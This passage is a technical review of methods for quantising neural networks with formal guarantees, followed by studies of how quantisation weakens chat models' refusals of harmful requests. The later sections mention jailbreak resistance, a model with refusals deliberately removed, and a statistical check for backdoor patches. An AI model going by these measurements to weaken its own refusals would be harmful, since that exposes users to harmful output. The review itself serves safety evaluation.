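The MNIST results are more informative because the test set has 10,000 images. In the journal version, GPFQ was more accurate in six of ten comparisons. Its advantage was more than 5 percentage points, or over 500 images, on both networks with 50 hidden neurons, although Matos and colleagues call the advantage small.

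### Proved equivalent but less accurate

Matos and colleagues then used NNEquiv to check the GPFQ networks against the originals. They report that only 8 of 31 were equivalent, although their tables mark nine as equivalent. They take this as evidence that accuracy does not show whether two networks are equivalent. Their tables also show that a network's result on their equivalence test is not a reliable guide to its accuracy.

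| Network | Method | Radius | Original accuracy | Quantised accuracy | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, one layer of 15 | CEG4N | 0.01 | 90.5% | 69.0% | yes |
| MNIST, one layer of 50 | CEG4N | 0.01 | 92.15% | 85.95% | yes |
| Wheat, one layer of 4 | GPFQ | 0.01 | 88.1% | 64.3% | yes |
| Iris, two layers of 15 | GPFQ | 0.01 | 90.0% | 93.3% | no |
| MNIST at 8 × 8 pixels, one layer of 10 | GPFQ | 0.01 | 79.04% | 79.48% | no |

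Six of the nine GPFQ results marked equivalent had lost more than 20 points of accuracy, while six of the 22 marked not equivalent were more accurate than the original.

The first row is the clearest case for CEG4N, because both verifiers accepted the same network, with 5 and 2 bits. The percentages fit a test set of 42 grains, of which the original classified 38 correctly and the quantised copy 29. Accuracy can fall this far despite the proof because the proof covers only three regions, each around one grain of a different variety. At radius 0.01, each region spans 2% of the range of each of the seven measurements, so the three together fill about four trillionths of the input space (3 × 0.02⁷).

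The counterexamples did not prevent the drop in accuracy. ESBMC took four rounds to reach these bit widths, but each counterexample lay within 0.01 of one of the three grains and so provided little information about other inputs. Larger regions seem to help. At radius 0.03, NNEquiv accepted a copy of the same network with 4 bits in both layers and no loss of accuracy. At 0.05, it accepted one with 5 and 3 bits and an accuracy of 85.7%. Matos and colleagues also observe that small regions favour poorly quantised networks, because the verifier is less likely to find counterexamples in such regions.

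The MNIST example shows that the problem also occurs with larger test sets. That quantised network classified 620 fewer of the 10,000 digits correctly than the original, even though NNEquiv proved that the two networks agree around one sample of each digit. One safeguard would be to compare the two networks on all the training data too, and reject any candidate that changes more than a few answers. This takes little computation because it only requires running both networks, without a verifier.

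Some of the GPFQ verdicts are also hard to reconcile. On the iris network with two layers of 10, the GPFQ copy had 36.7% accuracy in all three rows. The tables mark it as not equivalent at radii 0.01 and 0.03 but equivalent at 0.05. If the network and samples were the same, these verdicts can't all be correct, because any counterexample within the smaller radii is also within the larger one.

### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

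Matos and colleagues concede that their networks have few layers and at most hundreds of neurons in most cases, which makes them far smaller than state-of-the-art networks. They attribute this limit to the verifiers, which do not scale to large networks, and expect better verifiers to let the method handle larger ones. Faster analyses of quantisation error, such as the one by Debbas and colleagues, might make this possible, at least for checking ε-equivalence.

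A faster verifier would reduce the timeouts and allow larger regions, but the search would still miss good candidates, and the developer would still have to choose which regions matter. Matos and colleagues also point out that research on network equivalence has no established benchmarks, and that they knew of no similar method to compare with theirs.

### Later work

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments by late 2026, although the team released its code and data for the first evaluation as *Counter-Example Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement (CEG4N)* (2022).

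Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) use a similar loop to verify hardware in *Neural Model Checking*. They train a tiny network to prove that a chip design always behaves as specified. The network assigns a number to each state of the design, and this number must fall whenever the design takes a step towards violating the specification and must never rise otherwise. Since the number cannot fall for ever, a violation is impossible. They quantise the network and use an SMT solver to check these conditions for every possible step. If the solver finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data and train again. The method completed 180 of 194 tasks, and only four tasks needed retraining. The first candidate was usually good enough, as in the 2022 tests of CEG4N. Unlike CEG4N, this method does not need the quantised network to agree with the full-precision one, because the proof is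 about the quantised network itself.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, address the main weakness of CEG4N's guarantee, which is that it covers only tiny regions. They describe their work as the first formal guarantee that a quantised network's classifications are consistent with the original's. CEG4N had already offered one for small regions, so their advance is to cover every possible input.

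They use MILP to compute a threshold d for each class, rather than looking for a single quantised network that always agrees with the original. A quantised network can disagree with the original only when its own margin is at most d, so if the margin exceeds d, its answer matches the original's. Otherwise the system tries a 12-bit version, then a 16-bit version, and finally the original network. This resembles the margin rule, but it uses the quantised network's margin, which is available without running the original.

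The thresholds are conservative. On an MNIST network with two layers of 50 neurons, the 8-bit copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test images, but its margin was high enough to guarantee agreement on only 14%. The other images needed at least one more pass. If the work of multiplication grows with the square of the bit width, an image that needs both 8 and 12 bits takes 8² + 12² = 208 units of work, as much as one pass at 14.4 bits. For this network, starting at 12 bits took less computation. Across all the experiments, the system reduced multiplication work by a factor of 3.8 on average compared with the original networks.

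Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also simulated 10,000 encounters between aircraft, using small collision-avoidance networks they had trained themselves. The combined system reproduced the original networks' flight path in every encounter. When used alone, the 4-, 8-, 12- and 16-bit networks each produced a different path in some encounters.

The guarantee requires extra memory because the device has to store every version it may need. Keeping the 8-, 12- and 16-bit copies alongside the 32-bit original takes 68 bits per weight, more than twice the original's 32. The method therefore suits devices that need to save energy but have memory to spare, whereas CEG4N was designed to shrink the stored network.

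## From 2022: repairing, configuring and training quantised networks to meet a specification

CEG4N rounds the original weights and changes only the number of bits. From 2022, researchers also tried correcting the rounded weights, calculating the bit widths from the specification, and training low-bit networks that are easy to certify.

### Repairing individual neurons

*QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with CEG4N, keeps the bit widths and adjusts some of the weights. It runs the original and quantised networks on a set of images. Each image is a test, which passes if both networks assign it the same class and fails otherwise, whatever the correct label is.

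To find the neurons responsible, they borrow a method from software debugging, which suspects the lines of code that run more often in failing tests than in passing ones. Here a neuron counts as involved in a test if it is on in one network and off in the other. One of the seven scoring formulas they tried, Tarantula, is

score = f / (f + p)

where f is the share of failing tests that involve the neuron and p the share of passing tests. A neuron involved in 8 of 10 failing tests and 9 of 90 passing ones scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89.

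For each of the highest-scoring neurons, a solver then looks for small changes δᵢ to the incoming weights wᵢ:

minimise M, subject to

−M ≤ δᵢ ≤ M for every weight

Σ(wᵢ + δᵢ)·xᵢ > 0 for every test in which only the original neuron is on

Σ(wᵢ + δᵢ)·xᵢ < 0 for every test in which only the quantised neuron is on

The 3-bit version of the two-weight classifier has weights of 0.40 and −0.60 and picks the wrong class at (1, 0.7), where its score is −0.02. The smallest correction adds just over 0.0118 to both weights, giving about 0.412 and −0.588. At x1 = 1, this moves the boundary from 0.667 to just above 0.70. The tested input is now classified correctly, but the original network's boundary is at 0.75, so the two networks still disagree at (1, 0.72). The constraints cover only tested inputs, so satisfying them does not guarantee correct results on other inputs.

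The published constraints also do not cover tests in which the neuron's state already matches the original, so a repair can break answers that were right. They do not require the new weights to lie on the quantisation grid either. Rounding 0.412 and −0.588 back to steps of 0.2 gives 0.40 and −0.60 again, which undoes the repair.

The table gives the best accuracy for each network across the layers, scoring formulas and numbers of neurons that Song and colleagues tried. The first four networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the last classifies ImageNet images.

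| Network | Original | 8-bit weights | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3 | 66.48% | 66.20% | 66.46% |
| Conv5 | 72.90% | 72.64% | 72.58% |
| VGGNet | 78.67% | 78.57% | 79.29% |
| ResNet-18 | 79.32% | 79.16% | 79.20% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.80% | 65.86% | 70.77% |

The CIFAR-10 gains are small, and picking the best of many settings inflates them. The repair can hardly have caused the large MobileNetV2 gain. It changed 10 of the 1,000 neurons in the output layer, each of which scores one class. Changing 10 scores can correct an image only if its true class or the network's wrong answer is among those 10. The quantised network was wrong on about 34% of images, so repairing 10 random neurons could raise accuracy by at most 0.7 points on average. But doing so gave an average accuracy of 70.75%, almost the same as repairing the 10 most suspicious neurons. Most of the gain probably comes from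 some other difference between the two measurements, such as the test images or the way the software converted the network.

Repairs can also lower accuracy. In VGGNet's output layer, correcting one neuron gave 79.29% accuracy, but correcting five gave 69.04%. One likely reason is that the constraints match the sign of each class score, while the predicted class depends on which score is highest.

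The method's main advantage is that it can handle networks with millions of weights, because it solves a separate problem for each neuron. It is still slow. One VGGNet layer of 512 neurons took 9 hours, with no solution for 9% of the neurons.

### Solving for the number of fractional bits

In *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis for Neural Networks*, Benmaghnia, Martel and Seladji (2022) describe a tool that calculates the number formats from a limit on the output error. The developer chooses that limit and an integer size of 8, 16 or 32 bits. The tool then generates C code that uses only integer operations.

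Each fixed-point number has bits before and after the binary point. The tool runs sample inputs through the network to estimate how large each neuron's value can get, which sets the number of bits before the point. The unknowns are the numbers of fractional bits for each neuron and weight. If the limit is 0.02, the outputs need at least six fractional bits, because 2^(−6), about 0.016, is the largest power of two below 0.02. Other constraints keep each number within the chosen integer size, and a solver minimises the number of fractional bits.

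A number cut off after L fractional bits is wrong by at most 2^(−L). The error in a product of a weight w and an input x is therefore at most about

|x|·2^(−L_w) + |w|·2^(−L_x) + 2^(−L_u)

where L_w, L_x and L_u are the fractional bits of the weight, the input and the result. To keep the constraints linear, Benmaghnia and colleagues work with the exponents of these terms, and here their derivation goes wrong. It assumes that the exponent of a sum is at most the sum of the exponents. But 2^(−6) + 2^(−6) is 2^(−5), far more than 2^(−12). The solver can therefore accept formats that break the limit.

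Their worked example comes close to doing so. Its worst output error is 0.011, within the limit of 0.02. The two neurons that feed this output are off by about 0.0077 and 0.0022, and their weights of −5 and 12.4 turn these into errors of +0.039 and −0.027. Either error alone would exceed the limit, but they largely cancel.

The seven test networks had between 33 and 200 neurons. With 32-bit integers, the solver found formats for all seven at a limit of about 0.001. With 16 bits, it found none at a limit of 2^(−7), about 0.008. With 8 bits, three networks had no solution even at a limit of 1.

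The reported memory savings of 24–95% cover only one number per neuron and exclude the weights. The largest saving was from 600 bytes to 32, in a network whose 7,500 weights would take 30,000 bytes at 32 bits each. The C code also keeps its original integer size, so only hardware with adjustable number formats would benefit.

### Working backwards from a property

A limit on output error is an indirect way to preserve a property such as robustness. *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Quadapter, which starts from the property itself. It requires a full-precision network that already satisfies the property on a given region.

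Quadapter first works backwards from the output. For each layer, it approximates the set of safe values, called a preimage, from which the remaining full-precision layers always satisfy the property. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the tool takes the range that each neuron covers in the original network and widens all the ranges in a layer by the same proportion. A MILP solver finds the smallest widening at which some values would take the next layer outside its own safe set, and the tool stops just short of it.

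Suppose a hidden neuron's value lies between 2 and 3 over the region, and the network keeps the right class as long as that value is above 1.6. The tool can then widen the range by almost 0.4 on each side, to between 1.6 and 3.4. 4-bit weights fail the test if they let the value fall to 1.5, and 5-bit weights pass if they keep it between 1.9 and 3.1.

The tool then works forwards through the layers. In each layer it tries 1 to 16 fractional bits and accepts the first number that keeps the quantised layer inside its safe set. It calculates the quantised ranges with DeepPoly, the range-based verifier that Murray used for comparison. At the last layer the safe set is the property, so passing that check proves the property for the whole quantised network. If no number of bits works, the tool returns "unknown".

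Only the final check is necessary for the proof, since the earlier safe sets just guide the choice of bits. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a relaxed version that lets some neurons, for example a quarter of them, leave their safe ranges in every layer but the last. The table compares the two versions, with averages over the tasks each one solved. Bit widths are listed from the first layer to the last.

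| Images | Hidden layers | Original accuracy | Strict: bits | Strict: accuracy | Relaxed: bits | Relaxed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 of 100 | 97.79% | 6, 3 | 95.57% | 4, 4 | 96.59% |
| MNIST | 2 of 100 | 97.63% | 8, 6, 3 | 94.11% | 5, 4, 4 | 96.35% |
| MNIST | 3 of 100 | 97.39% | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 95.47% | 8, 5, 4, 4 | 96.08% |
| MNIST | 2 of 512 | 98.17% | 8, 6, 3 | 94.48% | 4, 4, 4 | 96.97% |
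| Fashion-MNIST | 1 of 100 | 87.86% | 6, 4 | 78.54% | 4, 4 | 83.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 of 100 | 88.45% | 8, 6, 3 | 79.43% | 5, 4, 4 | 84.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 of 100 | 87.22% | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 74.23% | 7, 5, 4, 4 | 85.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 of 512 | 88.70% | 8, 7, 3 | 75.98% | 4, 4, 4 | 83.07% |

(Zhang and colleagues count a layer's weights and its ReLUs as two layers, so they list the deepest networks as having six hidden layers.)

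The strict version solved at least 221 of 250 tasks on every network except the deepest ones, where it solved 175 and 180. It gave early layers the most bits, as Shanbhag and colleagues also recommend based on their noise analysis. But much of this pattern comes from the method's conservative approximations of the safe sets, which shrink with each step backwards through the network. The relaxed version solved more tasks on the deepest networks and used fewer bits in their early layers.

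The strict version of Quadapter lost 9 to 13 points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The relaxed version lost 1.5 to 5.6 points, perhaps partly because it had to use at least two fractional bits instead of one. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless call the loss of accuracy minor. Each task produced its own quantised network, with a proof covering one region around a single image, compared with ten regions in CEG4N's digit tests. Like CEG4N, Quadapter does not cover rounded activations.

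Zhang and colleagues also used Quadapter to check for backdoors. They wanted to rule out any patch, of a given size and in a given position, that makes the network assign at least 90% of images to a chosen class. A statistical test draws groups of five images and checks whether at least one image in each group resists every possible patch. If such a patch existed, all five images would change class in at least 0.9⁵, or 59%, of groups. At most 41% of groups could then contain a resistant image, so a clearly higher share is evidence that no such patch exists. Quadapter then searches for bit widths that keep all the resistant images it has collected resistant.

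It succeeded in 182 of 200 cases for patches of 3 by 3 pixels and 148 of 200 for patches of 5 by 5. One set of bit widths had to work for several images, so the first layer needed 9 to 15 bits on average. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 2.6 points. Each result is statistical evidence, with error rates set at 5%, and applies to one patch size, position and target class.

### Training for certification

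Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, train the low-bit network so that a simple range analysis can certify it. The analysis describes each input by a centre μ and a radius r, and calculates

new centre = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + b

new radius = |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …

For the earlier fixed-point neuron with weights of 9 and −20, the inputs have centres of 10 and 3 and radii of 4 and 3. The new centre is 90 − 60 = 30 and the new radius is 36 + 60 = 96, which gives the same range as before, from −66 to 126. Dividing by 16 and rounding down gives −5 and 7, and clipping at zero leaves a range from 0 to 7. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to the two ends of a range bounds everything in between.

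The analysis certifies an input if the lowest possible score of its class is above the highest possible score of every other class. In an ordinary network the score ranges usually grow too wide for this, so Lechner and colleagues penalise overlap between them during training. They treat rounding as having a slope of 1 so that training has a gradient to follow, and they slowly increase the permitted pixel change from 0 to 4 grey levels.

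After training, a verifier repeats the range analysis on each test image. If the analysis can't prove the network robust, the verifier tries a gradient attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half. The splitting must end because each region contains finitely many quantised images. The verifier is therefore complete given enough time, but Lechner and colleagues allowed only 20 seconds per image.

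The table gives ordinary accuracy and the share of images that each method certified at two sizes of pixel change. The earlier figures come from the bit-vector methods of Giacobbe et al. and Henzinger et al.

| Images | Method | Accuracy | Certified, 1 grey level | Certified, 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1% | 92% | 0% |
| MNIST | Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% | 53% |
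| MNIST | certified training | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Giacobbe and colleagues | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Henzinger and colleagues | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | certified training | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Henzinger and colleagues tested only some of the images, so their certified share on MNIST can exceed the accuracy. The networks also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training. But little of the improvement comes from the splitting, which reduced the share of undecided images on MNIST at 4 grey levels only from 3.51% to 3.47%.

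The method failed on CIFAR-10. With one training setting the network was 83.1% accurate, but the verifier certified none of the images. With two others, the certified share at 1 grey level rose to 28.4% and 34.1%, but accuracy fell to 30.0% and 39.6%. Lechner and colleagues attributed this to clipping. Wide ranges hit the limits of the 8-bit grid even when the actual activations do not, and the gradient there is zero, so training cannot narrow them. They suggest grids that adapt to the ranges instead of to the activations.

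Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also propose training several low-bit networks, for devices without room for the higher-precision copies that their main method needs. The device tries each 8-bit network in turn until one has a margin large enough to guarantee agreement with its own full-precision version. If none does, it returns the first network's answer with a warning. This reached 99.994% consistency on test data with about a quarter of the original's computation for multiplication. But the guarantee applies only to the network that answered, and separately trained networks can disagree, so an answer without a warning may still differ from that of the network the developer validated.

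### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Starting point | What it proves | Largest network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided search | original network and chosen regions | agreement on those regions | about 40,000 weights | fell 6 points in one MNIST test |
| QNNRepair | both networks and test images | nothing beyond the tests | 11 million weights | changed by −0.1 to +0.7 points on CIFAR-10 |
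| Fixed-point synthesis | original network and error limit | no sound bound, because of the faulty constraint | 10,000 weights | compared on only eight inputs per classifier |
| Quadapter | original network and a property it satisfies | the property on the chosen region | about 670,000 weights | fell 1 to 13 points |
| Certified training | training data and a radius | robustness around each certified image | seven-layer convolutional network | 99.2% on MNIST, at most 40% on CIFAR-10 if certifiable |

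Quadapter is the strongest option for a developer who has validated a particular network and needs to preserve a known property. Zhang and colleagues note that counterexample-guided search has to call a verifier repeatedly, which can take 20 minutes for a network with 100 neurons, and that the search cannot handle properties such as freedom from backdoors. For robustness around a sample, Quadapter's proof also implies agreement.

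Certified training produces a new network, so evidence about an earlier one does not apply to it. However, the proofs from certified training account for the rounding of activations. The range analysis takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so a device could check each new input as it arrives instead of relying on regions chosen in advance.

QNNRepair handles by far the largest networks because it leaves out the proof. A developer could combine it with a verifier by adding each counterexample the verifier finds to the failing tests and repairing again. This would use counterexamples to fix weights, as CEG4N uses them to choose bit widths, but every round would need a new verification, which would again limit the size of the network.

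### Targets that no quantisation in a family can meet

When Quadapter returns "unknown" or a genetic search finds nothing, a suitable quantised network may still exist. For example, Lechner and colleagues prove that if labelled points on a line are at least 2ε apart, some quantised network correctly classifies every grid value within ε of a point. Their proof treats each of these values as a separate example and builds a network large enough to classify them all. This approach is infeasible for images, because changing each of 784 pixels by up to 4 grey levels allows up to 9^784 versions of one image.

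Soltanalian (2026), in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, proves limits in the other direction for residual networks, in which each layer adds a small update to the current values. Each low-bit layer must choose its update from a fixed library, and all inputs go through the same sequence of layers. With D layers, each update is scaled by 1/D, so a deeper network takes more but smaller steps.

Suppose the library contains only "add 1" and "add 0". With 10 layers, choosing "add 1" three times raises the value by 0.3. More layers allow finer fractions, so the network can get as close as desired to any increase between 0 and 1. But it cannot add 0.3 to one input and 0.6 to another, because every sequence adds the same amount to both. The best compromise is to add 0.45, which is wrong by 0.15 on each input however many layers the network has.

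Soltanalian calls this minimum error the structural floor. It is the distance from the target to the nearest function that the library can approach with unlimited depth. For a network of finite depth, the best error differs from the floor by at most a constant divided by D, if the arithmetic is exact. If L and U are proven lower and upper bounds on the floor, R is the allowance for finite depth and other practical limits, and ε is the error the developer can accept, then

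U + R ≤ ε means that the target is achievable

L − R > ε means that it is impossible

Anything in between remains unresolved. The impossibility result rules out every network in the family, so a developer can abandon the design before training it. But the result concerns output error, not classification, and an error of 0.15 in every score changes no decision if all the margins are above 0.3.

Rounding can also make a deeper network worse. Suppose the network stores its values in steps of 0.1 and should add 1 in total. With 10 layers, each update is 0.1 and the total is correct. With 30 layers, each update is about 0.033, which rounds to zero, so the value never moves. If each layer can add a rounding error of up to ρ, the general bound on the error is roughly

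floor + C/D + D·ρ

where C is a constant, and the bound is lowest at a depth of about √(C/ρ). Keeping the rounded-off remainder and adding it to the next update solves the problem. In the 30-layer example, the value then rises by 0.1 every three layers and reaches 1. The remainder has to be stored more finely than the value itself, so this method moves the extra precision to another place instead of removing the need for it.

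These limits apply only to the chosen library, arithmetic and way of selecting layers. Adding an update that treats the two inputs differently could remove the floor of 0.15. Proving that a floor is positive requires a mathematical lower bound because, as Soltanalian stresses, a failed training run does not show that the target is out of reach.

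## From 2024: measuring the safety of quantised language models

The proofs in the earlier sections cover networks with at most a few million weights, while even a small chat model has more than a billion. Faster verifiers alone would not make such proofs possible for chat models, because a proof also requires an exact statement of the property.

The requirement that a quantised model agree with the original can be stated exactly, but tests have already shown that quantised language models violate it. Chen and colleagues' test of Qwen3-32B showed that 4-bit rounding often changes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 8-bit copies of three small chat models reproduced only 7%, 8% and 35% of the originals' replies exactly. Most such changes are harmless, so a useful property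 would have to pick out the harmful ones. A model that chooses 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10^640 different replies, and there is no agreed formula for which of them are harmful. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, asked five linguists to grade replies, and even they agreed only partly, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

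The evidence therefore comes from tests in which researchers send the same prompts to the original model and its quantised copy. A person or another language model, called a judge, then labels each reply. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

### Formats in use in 2026

Many versions of the same model can be in use at once. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) says that much local use relies on GGUF formats and that 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions are widespread. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Its formats include the 8-bit Q8_0 and the 4-bit Q4_K_M. AWQ and GPTQ quantise a model after training, using sample text to choose the rounded weights.

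Other formats keep a floating-point structure, including the 8-bit FP8 and the 4-bit NVFP4 and MXFP4. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compares FP8 and NVFP4 with Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. Servers may also quantise the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou describe this as a production default in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*.

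Some developers publish only low-precision weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4. Converting these weights to 16 bits does not restore the precision lost in rounding. Outsiders can test how the released models behave, but they have no full-precision version to compare them with and so cannot measure what quantisation changed.

### Mixed results in 2024

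Early studies disagreed on whether quantisation makes models less safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) summarises three of them. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong and colleagues found that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits or more. Kumar and colleagues found that moderate quantisation may help a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), while excessive quantisation can make it more vulnerable. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantised models were better at resisting attacks transferred from another model but worse at resisting direct ones.

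### The safest method depends on the model

Kharinaev and colleagues tested four quantisation methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which has had safety training, and Mistral-7B, which they describe as unaligned. To find questions that a safe model should refuse, they had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model was to decline each question in an existing benchmark, and dropped those with an average estimate below 50%. They then removed poor questions by hand, which left 1,067. The table gives the share of replies that the judge, Gemma 2 27B, labelled safe. Its labels matched human ones in 92% of cases.

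| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 16-bit, refusals deliberately removed | 63.3% | – |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The test had 1,067 questions, so chance could explain differences of two or three points, but not Mistral's loss of more than eight. Fewer bits did not always mean less safety. Llama was safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4.

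Kharinaev and colleagues conclude that vector quantisation, which rounds groups of weights together, is the safest approach at 2 bits. But both methods they tested at 2 bits use vector quantisation, so they didn't compare it with any other approach at 2 bits.

The linguists graded four of the Llama versions. They labelled 7.4% of the original's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for QUIK and 13.5% for QuIP# at 2 bits. They classed another 6.3% of the 2-bit replies as errors, such as gibberish or repetition.

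### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

Engineers often check a quantised model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar examined this shortcut with 45 quantised versions of six models, none with more than about 7 billion weights. Quality measures included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text. Kadadekar classified a version as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition. The table also includes a tenth version, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, whose quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

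| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
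| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The first version would have passed a quality check even though its refusal rate had fallen by 62 points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers. Two others, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

The evidence for the largest losses is strong, but classifications near the threshold are less certain. The judge's labels give somewhat smaller changes than the table for AWQ and GPTQ, at most 57 and 51 points respectively. For Q3_K_S they give at most 8 points, which would not count as a hidden danger. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling changed none of the ten classifications.

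Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure, 36 pairs in all, within each of the six models. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. About 97% of pairs would be mixed in this way by chance if quality and safety were unrelated, because six random signs all match only 2 times in 64. The mixed signs are therefore not strong evidence that models differ, but whether models differ or quality and safety are unrelated, a quality score is a poor guide to safety.

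A more promising screen is based on how refusals begin. Models that had lost refusals also tended to replace their stock opening phrases with more varied ones. A score built from four such features flagged all ten versions in the table and left 23 of the 45 in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds on the same data, and the screen avoids only the grading, since the model must still be run on harmful prompts.

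Multiple-choice safety tests can also mislead, because they test whether a model knows the right answer to a question about safety, not whether it refuses harmful requests. When Kharinaev and colleagues removed their Llama model's refusals, its SafetyBench score stayed at 73.9%, but the share of its replies that the linguists judged unsafe rose from 7% to 37%. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the share of harmful replies to a set of 939 forbidden requests rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

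Quantising only the key-value cache can also reduce refusals with little change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Xu and colleagues tested eleven models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals collapsed varied by four bits between model families, so no single width was safe for all of them.

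### Rounding compared with random errors

A 4-bit copy's refusals might differ from the original network's because of its particular rounding errors, or because any equally large change to the original would have the same effect. Kaya tried to separate these explanations using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

The first test gave the model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written, and the model could continue that reply or stop complying. In the second, the model wrote its whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. A judge decided whether each reply did what the prompt asked. Kaya had chosen what to test using a separate set of 200 jailbreak prompts, and registered the main tests before running them.

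To see how much the labels vary, Kaya first tested 8-bit copies. On the begun replies, 3–10% of the labels changed, but in both directions, so the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. A changed label on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of damage. If a share c of the labels on n prompts changes, and changes in either direction are equally likely, the overall rate shifts with a standard deviation of about

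√(c/n)

Qwen2.5-3B's main 4-bit copy changed 18% of the 562 labels, with 68 becoming harmful and 33 becoming harmless. This raised the harmful share from 18.0% to 24.2%, a shift of 6.2 points. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the shift would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the observed shift is about 3.5 standard deviations.

Llama-3.2-3B did not shift on that test, but its 4-bit copy complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original model did (34.8% compared with 45.0%). Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly on either test. The table shows how much several versions of the first two models changed on the test where each model's main 4-bit copy had shifted. A positive number means more compliance with harmful prompts.

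| Version | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, begun replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Main 4-bit copy | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Reversed rounding errors | – | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | – | +0.4 | −1.1 |

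For the last two rows, Kaya changed the 16-bit weights by the same amount as rounding does. The reversed version moves each weight the same distance in the opposite direction. In the two-weight classifier from the first section, 3-bit rounding lowers 0.45 to 0.40, so the reversed version would raise it to 0.50. At x1 = 1, the boundary would then move up from 0.75 to 0.83, instead of down to 0.67 as it does with rounding. For the random errors, Kaya shuffled the real rounding errors within groups of 64 weights in three versions and used bell-shaped noise in three others.

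The random errors had almost no effect on average, so neither model has a strong general tendency to become more or less compliant when its weights change. Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding errors. Reversing those errors seemed to reverse the shifts, although neither reversed version differed significantly from the original. Doubling the errors made the shifts larger, and halving them made Llama's smaller.

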